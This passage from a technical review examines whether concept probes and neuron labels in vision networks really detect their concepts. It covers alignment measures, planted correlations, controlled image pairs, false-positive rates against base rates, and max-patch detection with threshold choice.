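A second measure, the segmentation score, uses unaltered photographs. A linear score is a sum, so we can split it into 49 contributions, one from each position in the 7 × 7 grid, with an equal share of the constant b added to each. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. Ordinary probes scored 0.16, so on average 84% of the positive contributions came from outside the object. The score depends on object size, since a probe that spread its positive contributions evenly over the picture would also score 0.16 if the objects filled 16% of it. Each grid position in a late layer also draws on pixels well beyond its own square, so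 a contribution from inside the outline can still reflect the surroundings.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, asks how much the score moves when an image changes in a way that leaves the concept in place. If Δz is the resulting change in activations and v has length 1, the robustness is

R = 1 − |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

averaged over images. R is 1 if the change is at right angles to v, and 0 if the change is entirely along v. Ordinary probes scored 0.989 for mirror-image flips, 0.982 for conversion to grey, 0.978 for added noise and 0.938 for new backgrounds.

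These high R values aren't evidence of alignment. In a space with 100,352 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so a random vector would have an average R above 0.997 while detecting nothing. Comparing the changes with one another is more informative. About 6% of the change from a new background lay along the ordinary probe's vector, compared with 1% to 2% for the other changes.

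### Outlines, pooling and more images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then tried to build better-aligned probes. One method, the segmentation probe, uses the object outlines during training. An ordinary probe learns from one label per image, but a segmentation probe learns from 49, each marking whether the object is present at one grid position. For "car", ordinary probes responded most to wheels and scene elements such as roads, while segmentation probes responded to shiny metal.

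Another method, spatial pooling, sums the activations over the grid and trains the probe on the resulting 2,048 values, so the probe is insensitive to where a feature appears. Without pooling, probes for "building" often put a lot of weight on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. Pooled probes put much less weight on those corners.

The results below are for probes trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. "Mixed" is the average of an ordinary vector and a segmentation vector.

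| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
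| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

At 63%, the segmentation probe has the lowest accuracy on ordinary photographs and isn't much use as a detector, but it does better than the ordinary classifier on all three alignment measures. Two of those measures favour it by design, since its training rewards contributions inside the outline. It loses only four points on the pasted images, which suggests that their strangeness alone doesn't explain the ordinary probe's 28-point loss. The pooled mixed probe looks like the best compromise, with the highest ordinary accuracy in the table and a hard accuracy close to the best.

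Pooling improved almost every entry and costs nothing. Still, no method got above 61% on objects with random backgrounds, when guessing gives 50%.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, as the theory predicts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training sets from 10 to 250 images of each kind, the ordinary and segmentation probes kept improving but the difference of means did not. They explain this with the example of a feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive images. The one image without it barely changes the average, but a classifier that gets that image wrong can adjust its weights. With more images, the synthetic pictures for the ordinary "dog" probe increasingly showed eyes and snouts, and those for "car" showed less of the surroundings.

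### Evidence that probes capture part of the concept

The same study contains evidence in the probes' favour. ResNet-50's 1,000 categories include 117 breeds of dog. If the "dog" vector represents dogs, moving the activations along it should raise the outputs for those breeds more than for other categories. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with TCAV and found scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to the neutral 0.5 for most other categories. The scores were higher for dog breeds with every type of probe they tried.

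A vector that represented only lawns or living rooms would probably not favour dog breeds over nearly everything else. So the probe had captured something specific to dogs, possibly among other things. Some related categories, such as primates, also showed smaller rises, which suggests that part of the vector represents animals more generally. Pooling reduced these rises.

The peak was missing from several late layers, even though linear probes usually become more accurate in later layers. The common practice of choosing the layer with the highest accuracy could therefore produce a less well-aligned probe. Training on more images helped most methods only slightly.

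### Planting a correlation on purpose

In real photographs nobody knows every feature that accompanies a concept. Artificial images avoid this problem. Nicolson and colleagues built a generator called Elements, which draws pictures containing several small objects with a chosen colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. They trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset:

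- Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- Only triangles can be red, although triangles can have other colours.
- All triangles are red, and all red objects are triangles.

In the first version, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, which is closer to most real cases, they had a small positive similarity. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. This was unavoidable because the two properties always occurred together in the third version, so no set of examples drawn from its pictures could show which one the label referred to.

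Nicolson and colleagues also found negative similarities between the vectors for properties that exclude each other. An object can have only one colour, so the vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green". A low score for red could therefore mean that the picture contains little red, or that it contains a lot of blue.

Even a small overlap produced a false explanation. In the second version, the network had to recognise striped triangles. "Red" got a high TCAV score for this class, which would mean that redness made the network more likely to predict a striped triangle. Yet the network found the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it is unlikely to have relied on colour. The score was more likely high because the "red" vector also partly represented triangles.

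In earlier work, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted correlations to test explanation methods. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They kept networks in which adding this signal to an image of another class switched the prediction more than 85% of the time. When the tester supplied examples of the signal, TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes and rarely gave false positives, but it did poorly on blur. When the tester supplied only the ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks looked alike. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty network only if someone had told them what to look for. This work tested what networks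 use, not whether probes are aligned, but tests of alignment face the same difficulty, because a researcher who replaces the background will find a probe's reliance on roads but may miss its reliance on wheels.

### Position, layer and choice of comparison

A probe can also learn where a concept appears in its training images. When Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on Elements pictures with stripes only on the left, the weights were large on the left side of the grid and close to zero elsewhere. Such a probe is unlikely to detect stripes on the right. When the stripes could appear anywhere, the weights were even on average, although individual vectors could still favour one side.

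Nicolson and colleagues also tested whether vectors for the same concept in two layers represent the same thing. They added the "striped" vector to the activations of one layer of ResNet-50 and let the network compute the next layer. They then compared the result with adding the next layer's own "striped" vector there. Equivalent vectors would have produced the same result. The results differed, even after the researchers adjusted the next layer's vector to minimize the difference, though they were closer than for random vectors. Yet the "striped" probe was more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents different components of the concept.

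This can reverse an explanation. In Elements, TCAV suggested that crosses counted for a class in one layer and against it in the next, although the shape probes in every layer were more than 93% accurate. The researchers scored how well layers agreed on the direction of a concept's influence, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in ordinary photographs. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower.

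Nicolson and colleagues' work on skin lesions shows how these problems combine in practice. They trained probes for features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, and for incidental features such as rulers and dark corners. The probes for incidental features were 80% to 90% accurate. With random lesion images as negatives, the medical probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%, but alignment seemed to get worse, since these negatives made "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures look alike. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical probes could support a meaningful explanation.

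Taking all the training images from the same class partly solves this problem for an incidental feature like a ruler. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that this is usually necessary if the vector is to represent the feature alone. If every image shows a melanoma, some with rulers and some without, the probe can't use signs of melanoma to detect rulers. This controls for whatever distinguishes the classes, but the probe could still learn something that accompanies rulers within a class, such as a particular clinic's lighting.

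### Images that differ in one thing

The most thorough control is to use pairs of images that are identical except for the concept. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, made such pairs with CARLA, a driving simulator. They rendered a street with a pedestrian, then the same street without one, keeping the weather and camera position the same. The buildings and the road appear equally often with and without a pedestrian, so the probe can't use them to detect one.

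The study covered four concepts:

- presence, of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel
- count, from zero to four pedestrians or barrels
- spatial relationship, meaning which of a truck's indicators is on or which side of the road a pedestrian is on
- orientation, meaning whether a pedestrian or bicycle is heading left or right

The researchers generated 500 images per answer at each distance, from 5 to 50 metres, and tested the probes in a simulated town they hadn't used for training. They examined five vision-language models with fewer than four billion parameters, one of them in two versions. In each, a vision encoder processes the image, and a language model then combines the result with a question about the image.

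They reported accuracy on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Accuracy for presence was close to 100% at 5 to 20 metres, from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards. It was lower at 30 to 50 metres, especially for barrels, which at 30 metres take up only 34 × 43 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 image. Accuracy for count was somewhat lower than for presence.

Orientation was much harder. The first probes used activations averaged over the whole image, which removes information about where things are. They barely detected which way a pedestrian was walking, at any distance or in any layer. When probes received separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, results improved at 5 metres in some models' vision encoders, particularly for bicycles. At 20 metres or more, these probes were also close to chance for bicycles. The form of the average also mattered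 for the indicator on the truck. In the vision encoder, probes on whole-image averages scored near 0%, while probes on separate averages reached about 85% and 73% in the two best models at 5 metres. A probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter discarded the relevant information.

Theodoridis and colleagues also checked whether the vectors represented the intended concepts. Adding a probe's vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, could change the model's description of the scene in the expected way. In one example, a person crossing a rural road disappeared from the description while the red barn and the cornfields stayed. This worked for presence, count and spatial relationship, but not for orientation. They also tested the probes on real photographs of pedestrians at about 5 metres. Depending on the model, the presence probes classified 82% to 98% of 168 photographs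 correctly, and the count probes 62% to 90% of 52. So a probe trained on controlled images can be good evidence about a large, nearby pedestrian, even outside the simulator.

A probe can even be better evidence than the model's own answer. When one model was asked which of a truck's indicators was on, at 5 metres, its answers were close to guessing, but a probe on its final activations was almost perfect.

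However, an image pair controls only for what stays the same across its two images. In the pedestrian pairs, one image showed a pedestrian and the other an empty stretch of road, so the probe only had to detect that something was there. In most of the models, the vectors for pedestrian presence and barrel presence were more similar to each other than to those for other concepts. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes had found a general concept of presence. It also suggests that a barrel could set off a probe meant to detect pedestrians. Pairs with a pedestrian in one image and a barrel in the same place in the other would test this.

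### The same concept in different kinds of image

Researchers can rarely get such pairs from real photographs, so Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, approximated them. To find the direction from "two" to "three" in handwritten digits, they paired each image of a 2 with an image of a 3, choosing matches that minimized the total distance between activations. They subtracted the activations within each pair and checked whether the differences aligned more closely than those from random pairs. They repeated this for raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres, and tested whether the direction from one type of image also fitted the others.

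They tested 46 vision encoders on ten such changes, including clean to dirty, young to old and dog to horse. They found a consistent direction within a single type of image in 99.1% of 2,530 tests, but directions from different types of image agreed better than chance in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. In one network trained on labelled categories, agreement between types for "two" and "three" was no better than chance in 8 of the 12 comparisons. A "three" probe trained on photographs of hands in that network would have learned something closer to "three raised fingers". Testing it on held-out photographs of hands would not reveal this, because the accompanying feature, the type of image, would be the same in all of them.

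The result depended heavily on the concept. The direction from dog to horse agreed between types of image, such as photographs and sketches, in 99.3% of tests, and the direction from young to old in 94.6%, but the direction from dry to wet agreed in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that objects keep their shape across types of image, while the visual signs of dirt on a carpet and in a swimming pool have less in common. This is more encouraging for probes that detect objects than for probes that detect states or numbers.

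Agreement can be better than chance and still be weak. In a CLIP model, all 12 comparisons for "two" and "three" passed the test, but the average cosine similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29 between types, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a type. The matching also relies on the model's own activations, assuming that images with similar activations differ only in number. If the activations barely reflect stroke width, the pairs won't control for it.

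Sonthalia and colleagues also used the directions as probes. A direction from one type of image classified another type more accurately in models whose directions agreed more. But they first shifted the zero point to the middle of the new type's activations, estimated from five labelled images of each class. A direction can work on a new type of image even if the old threshold does not, so a user who keeps that threshold could get wrong answers even when the direction is well aligned.

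## Counts on annotated photographs: how often a strong activation means the concept is there

To measure how often a pedestrian probe is right on ordinary photographs, researchers have to run it on a large annotated collection and count the hits and false alarms. Comparing two images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present can show what the probe responds to, but it doesn't account for how rare pedestrians may be in ordinary photographs or how many other things could set the probe off.

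### Matching neurons to outlined regions

Bau and colleagues introduced this kind of count in *Network Dissection*. They measured how much the area where a neuron fired overlapped with the outlines people had drawn around each concept. They scored each neuron against 1,197 concepts and named it after the one with the highest overlap, if that overlap passed the cutoff of 0.04.

That cutoff is easy to meet for small concepts and impossible to meet for large ones. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions and the concept covers 2% of them. To reach a ratio of 0.04, the two areas need to overlap at only about 0.1% of positions, so four-fifths of the neuron's firing area can lie outside the concept. If the concept covers 15% of positions, the ratio can't exceed 0.5/15, or 0.033, even if the neuron fires only on the concept. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks,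 and they found that a different cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cutoff is much less useful for judging whether a lamp is present when a "lamp" neuron fires.

They also asked people to check the names. Raters saw the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, with the relevant patches highlighted, and judged whether the name described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. (All of these cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable.)

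A neuron whose 15 strongest images all contain lamps can still fire almost as strongly for hundreds of other things, or miss most lamps. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) measured both kinds of error and found that the most selective neurons in AlexNet had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of neurons that earlier researchers had described as object detectors in two other networks. Some popular measures of selectivity, including one based on precision, had made the neurons look like much better detectors than they were. Researchers still don't agree on which measure to use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists studies that rely on recall alone and others that rely on precision, overlap or accuracy.

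### Naming 64 neurons in a scene classifier

The Dalal group at Kansas State University has published unusually detailed counts for one small layer. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a relative of ResNet-50 to sort photographs into ten scenes, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection with detailed object annotations, and the network classified 86% of the validation images correctly. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons, each of which outputs one number per photograph. The researchers named them as follows:

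1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and record each neuron's highest activation.
2. Put images that reach at least 80% of that maximum in a positive set, and those at 20% or less in a negative set.
3. Search about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for a label that fits the objects in the positive images but not those in the negative ones.
4. Search Google Images for the label, and accept it if at least 80% of the photographs found activate the neuron.

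Neuron 1, for example, got the label "cross walk". It activated on 165 of 186 new photographs (88.7%) from a Google search for that term, so the researchers accepted the label. They accepted 20 labels this way.

The fourth step was necessary because the fit in the third step was above 96% for every neuron and so gave little information. The label "dishcloth, toaster" had a fit of 99.9%, but only 16% of the Google photographs for that label activated its neuron, compared with 39% of the photographs for other labels. Fit is the share of images in the two sets that the label sorts correctly, so it has the same weakness as any accuracy measure. If few images reach 80% of a neuron's maximum, a label can score well by excluding the many images with low activations.

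However, the fourth step tests only recall, so a neuron that fired for every photograph would pass. Neuron 43, labeled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), fired for 95.5% of the photographs from that search but also for 85.0% of all the others.

### The buffet neuron

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured these false alarms in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They considered up to three labels per neuron and kept those with a recall above 80%. For each remaining label, they took non-target photographs from Google searches for other labels and counted how many activated the neuron above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of its maximum.

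(The 2023 paper describes the same percentages as activations above 80% of the maximum. That is hard to square with the later counts, in which neuron 43 exceeds 60% of its maximum on only 2.9% of non-target photographs. "Above zero" is the more plausible reading.)

Neuron 62 has the label "buffet". At the lowest threshold it fired for 83.6% of buffet photographs and 32.7% of the others. How likely a buffet is when it fires also depends on the base rate. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π, Bayes' rule gives

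precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 5% of a user's photographs show a buffet. Out of 1,000 photographs, 50 have a buffet and 950 don't:

| | Buffet | No buffet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 42 | 311 | 353 |
| Neuron stays silent | 8 | 639 | 647 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 353 firings are correct, or about 12%. The same neuron, with the same error rates, would be correct in 418 of 582 firings, or about 72%, on a balanced test set of 500 photographs with a buffet and 500 without. More than half the firings would be correct only if more than 28% of the photographs showed a buffet.

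The buffet neuron is still somewhat useful at a base rate of 5%. When it fires, the probability of a buffet rises from 5% to 12%, and when it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1%. Someone could use it to rule out photographs before looking more closely at the rest. The central reservation neuron has higher recall, but its firing would raise the probability of a central reservation only from 5% to 5.6%.

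### An error margin is a false-positive rate

Dalal and colleagues define a label's error margin as the share of non-target photographs that activate the neuron. They want users to see this number next to a detection so they can judge how far to trust it. For the buffet neuron, the margin at 20% of maximum activation is 12.4%, and they conclude that a detection at this level is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases".

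The 12.4% is the share of photographs without a buffet that exceed the threshold, so it doesn't give the chance that a detection is wrong, which is a share of the detections. In 1,000 photographs with a base rate of 5%, about 118 of the 950 without a buffet would exceed the threshold. At most 42 of the 50 with a buffet would do so, since raising the threshold can't increase recall. At least 74% of the detections would therefore be wrong.

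A neuron's false-positive rate and the share of its firings that are wrong can be close on a balanced test set, which may make it easier to overlook when someone confuses them. At the lowest threshold, the buffet neuron's false-positive rate is 33%, and 28% of its firings are wrong if equal numbers of photographs do and don't contain the concept. The gap is larger when the concept is rare, as most concepts are in most collections of photographs.

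Readers can still use the margins as false-positive rates and combine them with the recall and an estimate of the base rate to calculate the precision.

### Higher thresholds and groups of neurons

Raising the threshold removes most false alarms. Dalal and colleagues also tried requiring several neurons with related labels to fire together. The table gives some of their results on Google photographs, in percent:

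| Label and neurons | Recall, above zero | False positives, above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet, 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Central reservation, 43 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Skyscraper, 63 | 94.4 | 51.6 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Skyscraper, 22 and 54 | 97.2 | 47.4 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Skyscraper, 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

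The drop in false positives looks impressive, but Dalal and colleagues report recall only for activations above zero. The higher thresholds must also miss some of the target photographs, and we don't know how many. If the concept appears in 5% of photographs, the buffet neuron's recall above 60% of its maximum activation would have to be at least 16% for half of those activations to be correct. Its recall may well be that high, but we can't tell from the published counts.

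The tradeoff in using groups is clearer, because both the false positive rate and recall are available at the lowest threshold. Requiring all four skyscraper neurons to fire, rather than neuron 63 alone, cuts the false positive rate from 51.6% to 13.1% but also reduces recall from 94.4% to 80.6%. If 5% of images contain a skyscraper, precision rises from 9% to about 24%.

The neurons in a group tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 fire for 55%, 70% and 52% of non-target photographs, respectively. If their errors were independent, all three would fire together for 20% of these photographs, but they do so for 29%.

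Skyscrapers are also a favourable case. "Skyscraper" is one of the ten scenes the classifier was trained to recognise, so it isn't surprising that several neurons respond to it. A concept that didn't help with that task might not have four neurons to combine.

### From Google searches to re-annotated photographs

The search term used to find a photograph is only a rough label for what it shows. The non-target photographs for "road" came from searches such as "cross walk" and "central reservation", and many of them presumably show a road. If so, some of the road neurons' activations that were counted as false alarms were correct detections.

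Dalal and colleagues checked the rates on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images. The existing annotations were too incomplete, so they paid online workers to add missing concepts from a list of 33. Five people labeled each batch of 30 images, marking every concept that applied.

At the lowest threshold, the false-positive rate was lower on ADE20K than on Google photographs for 28 of the 33 concepts. It fell from 44.6% to 8.5% for the pair of road neurons and from 43.4% to 11.5% for the pair of building neurons. Better labels probably explain part of this, but the two sets contain different mixes of scenes. The network had also been trained for its task on ADE20K photographs, so they were closer to its training data than the Google photographs were. For the four skyscraper neurons together, the rate fell from 13.1% to 3.0%. If recall stayed at 80.6%, precision at a base rate of 5% would be about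 58%, more than twice the estimate from Google photographs.

The buffet neuron did worse. Its false-positive rate rose from 32.7% to 40.1%. At a base rate of 5%, that would reduce its precision from 12% to 10%. At 20% of its maximum activation, the false-positive rate more than doubled, from 12.4% to 25.8%.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error margins from Google photographs also hold on ADE20K or are even too high. They ran 132 statistical tests, one for each concept at each threshold, and called a concept confirmed if the test indicated fewer non-target activations on ADE20K, which happened 72 times. But their own percentages contradict some of the confirmations. Above 60% of maximum activation, the false-positive rate was higher on ADE20K than on Google photographs for 11 of the 23 confirmed concepts, and for 18 of all 33. For "cross walk", confirmed at the 40% level, the rate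 was 9.8% on ADE20K and 1.5% on Google photographs.

So the reassuring conclusion fits weak activations better than strong ones. A user who wants few false alarms would rely on strong activations, but for these, a rate measured on one collection was often too low for the other.

### How far the scores overlap

Linear probes on newer networks have a similar problem within a single photograph. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many vision models, in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation vector z for each patch at every layer. A patch's concept score is z·v, so one photograph gets hundreds of scores for "car".

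For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of patches that show it with the scores of patches from photographs without it. They left out the other patches of photographs that contain the concept, because a transformer passes information between patches and a patch of sky could contain information about a car elsewhere in the picture. For images, they tested CLIP and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that answers questions about images.

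In early layers, the scores of patches that showed the concept overlapped almost completely with those of patches from photographs without it. In deeper layers, the two sets of scores separated only partly. At best, about 40% of the patches that showed the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the patches from photographs without it. In one photograph, a car's wing mirror reflects a dog. The "person" scores were fairly high on the dog, although there was no person in the picture, and many patches of the car had "car" scores no higher than the background's.

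Goldberg and colleagues conclude that most concept patches are "largely indistinguishable" from the rest. That is somewhat too strong, because the 98th percentile is a demanding standard. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, having 40% of car patches above that level would mean that a random car patch scored higher than a random non-car patch 90% of the time. But the real distributions have a long upper tail, so the remaining 60% of car patches probably overlap with non-car patches more than this calculation suggests.

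### Why the highest scores pull away

Goldberg and colleagues trace the long upper tail to attention, which passes information between patches in a transformer. For each patch, attention computes a weighted average over all patches, with more weight on those that match it well, and adds the result to the patch's own activations. A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel using different kinds of match.

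Some heads match patches by how strongly both express a concept, and add to the activations along the same direction v. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the patches' concept scores, an idealised head of this kind changes the score of patch i to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1. The number γ sets how strongly the concept guides the matching, and λ sets how much the head adds. A patch with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring patches, so it receives a larger addition.

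Their main theorem describes the gap Δ between the scores of any two patches after one such step:

Δ′ = (1 + λγV) Δ

V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged as the matching score moves from one patch's value to the other's. It is positive unless all the scores are equal, so every gap grows. A second theorem shows that gaps grow faster near the top when the attention-weighted scores are skewed, with many low values and a few high ones.

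For example, if eight of ten patches score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, then after one step the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the low patches and the middle one grows from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the middle and top patches grows from 1 to 1.39. With many more steps, nearly all attention would go to the most extreme patches. All the high-scoring patches would then receive almost the same addition, and the ratios between their scores would approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers to reach that stage.

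Goldberg and colleagues found at least one head of this kind for every concept in every model, and typically six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads shrank the gap between the top 5% of patches and the middling ones more than removing random heads did. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the gap, at least in the layer where they were removed. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from.

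The theorems also hold whatever v represents. If a "car" vector points partly towards roads, the same operation will amplify the scores of road patches. The mechanism explains why a few patches have scores that stand out, but those patches may show something that often appears with the concept rather than the concept itself.

### Detection from the highest patch

If the clearest evidence lies in a few patches, averaging over the whole photograph dilutes it. Goldberg and colleagues instead look only at the highest patch score and report the concept as present if that score exceeds a threshold. They call the patches above the threshold SuperActivators.

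They tested this on three annotated collections: COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and the Pascal and OpenSurfaces parts of Broden. OpenSurfaces covers mostly materials, such as leather, granite and clear plastic. The table gives F1 for linear probes on Llama, averaged over concepts with more weight on common ones:

| Method | COCO | Pascal | OpenSurfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random patch | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
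| Vector that summarises the image | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Average over patches | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Highest patch | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Scoring each image by its highest patch worked best on all three. On COCO it beat averaging over patches by 16 points and asking the model directly by 14. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.83 would mean that about one firing in six is wrong, and the F1 of 0.57 for materials would mean that more than four in ten are. The same method reached 0.997 on computer-generated pictures of a single coloured shape.

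This comparison favours the probes in two ways. The probes needed labelled images for training and additional ones for choosing a threshold and a layer, whereas asking the model requires none. The model is also a fairly small one from 2024, so its F1 of 0.69 doesn't show how a probe would compare with asking a current model directly.

The average F1 of 0.83 gives more weight to common concepts, for which a high F1 is easier to reach. A detector that fires for every image gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of images that contain the concept. This is 0.67 for a concept in half of the images and 0.10 for one in 5%. The F1 for a rare object is therefore likely to be lower than 0.83.

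Goldberg and colleagues also varied the share of concept patches that scored above the threshold. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5% to 10% of the patches showing the concept exceeded it. A lower threshold detected more patches with the concept but also included too many patches without it. A moderately high score was therefore poor evidence that a patch showed the concept, even though most patches that did show it scored no higher.

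Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't follow this pattern. On COCO, SAE features on CLIP had an F1 of 0.58 with either the highest patch or the average over patches, while linear probes on CLIP reached 0.79 with the highest patch. The threshold also made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training, which suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, may already have reduced the contrast between them.

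The top patches also helped to show where a concept is. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the activations of each image's top patches and made a heat map from that average instead of the general concept vector. On COCO, the new maps matched human outlines at least as well as the general vector's maps with all nine heat-map methods they tried. In one photograph, the general vector's map for "person" highlighted jars and pans, while the new map concentrated on the person. The comparison used only images that contained the concept, so it doesn't show what the maps look like when a detection is false.

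### The maximum of many patches

A rule such as "trust the highest score" can fail badly without the right threshold. Most OpenSurfaces photographs that contain a concept have at least one patch above the 98th percentile, which suggests high recall. However, by definition, 2% of the patches in photographs without the concept are also above it. Since each photograph has many patches, many photographs without the concept may also have at least one above the threshold.

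CLIP ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that Goldberg and colleagues used, cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches. If the patches were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the 98th percentile would be

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

More than 99% of the photographs without the concept would set off a false alarm.

Real patches aren't independent, because neighbouring ones often show the same wall or sky and attention makes them more alike. High scores therefore cluster in fewer photographs. The false-alarm rate would be 33% if the 256 patches behaved like 20 independent ones, and 2% if they all passed the threshold together. Goldberg and colleagues' whole-photograph counts at the 98th percentile cover only photographs containing the concept, so they don't show where in this range the real rate lies.

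Their detector avoids the problem because they set its threshold on the highest score in each photograph, not on individual patches. If each photograph had 256 independent patches, keeping false alarms to 5% of photographs would require a threshold that only 0.02% of patches exceed, compared with 2% at the 98th percentile.

Such a threshold depends on the number of patches. A photograph of 336 × 336 pixels has 576 patches of the same size, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 11% if the patches were independent. False positives also add up across concepts. A user who runs 100 detectors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, should expect about five false concepts in a photograph that contains few of the 100.

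### Choosing a threshold

Some thresholds require no labels. Bau and colleagues set each neuron's threshold so that it fires at 0.5% of positions, regardless of how common its concept is. If the concept covers only 0.1% of positions, at least 80% of the firing area must be wrong. Dalal and colleagues set each threshold at a fraction of the neuron's highest recorded activation. That value comes from a single photograph, so one odd image can raise all of the neuron's thresholds.

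Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold for each concept using labelled validation images. They take the highest patch score in each image and choose the threshold that gives the best F1. This method needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, but the threshold depends on how common the concept is in the validation set.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also makes a detector report leather in some photographs that probably contain none. F1 is twice the number of correct firings, divided by the number of firings plus the number of images with the concept. Letting the detector fire for one more image, which contains the concept with probability p, adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore improves when p is greater than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.83, the ideal threshold lets the detector fire when the concept is only 42%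 likely. If the best possible F1 is 0.57, the detector fires at 28%.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried a single rule for all concepts, setting each threshold so that 10% of the patches showing the concept exceed it. F1 fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80 on COCO and from 0.57 to 0.55 on OpenSurfaces. This saves tuning, but someone still has to mark which patches show the concept, which takes more work than labelling whole images. The rule also doesn't use photographs without the concept, so nothing in it limits false alarms.

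Anyone who acts on individual detections would do better to start from the precision they need. Suppose a user wants nine out of ten detections to be correct, the concept appears in 5% of photographs, and the detector has a recall of 80%. By Bayes' rule, the false-positive rate can then be at most about 0.5%. To be 95% confident that it is that low, the user would have to run the detector on about 640 photographs without the concept and get no false positives. A test set of 100 such photographs, like the one Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used for each object, is too small to establish this, even if the detector makes no mistakes on it.

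## Comparison with human judgement: whether closeness to training examples means a better fit

A very high score for "car" may not mean that the photograph shows an especially good example of a car. Psychologists use "typicality" to mean how good an example of a category people judge something to be. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, give the example of a pigeon, which is a typical bird, and a penguin, which isn't. People largely agree on such judgements. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they also confirm more quickly that a typical item belongs to its category, and recall typical members more often.

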